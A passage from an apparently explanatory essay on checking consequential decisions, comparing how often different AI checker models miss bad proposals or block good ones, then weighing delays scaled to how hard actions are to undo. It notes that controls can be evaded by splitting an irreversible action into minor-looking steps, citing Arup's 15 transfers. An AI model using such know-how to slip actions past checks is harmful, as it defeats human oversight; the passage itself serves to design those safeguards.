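| Another leading model | 4.8% | 11% |
| A weaker model with different blind spots | 3.6% | 38% |
| A leading model with fully independent errors | 0.6% | 15% |

The weaker model stops more bad proposals than the second leading model, even though it is wrong about a third of the time, because its errors rarely coincide with the first model's. But it also blocks more than three times as many good ones. That could be worthwhile when a decision might cause a disaster, especially if a person reviews everything the weaker model rejects. For routine approvals, it would waste a great deal of time. An institution can estimate its own figures by testing each pair of systems on old cases with known faults.

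The length of a delay could depend on how hard the action is to undo. An agency could change a web page at once, hold a large payment to a new account for a day, and wait much longer before releasing an AI model that anyone can download and copy, because nobody can recall the copies. Institutions would then argue about which category an action belongs in, and urgent cases would need an exception that impostors will try to use. People can also split an irreversible action into steps that each look minor. Arup's employee made 15 transfers, so a rule delaying large payments would have to apply to the total going to new accounts.
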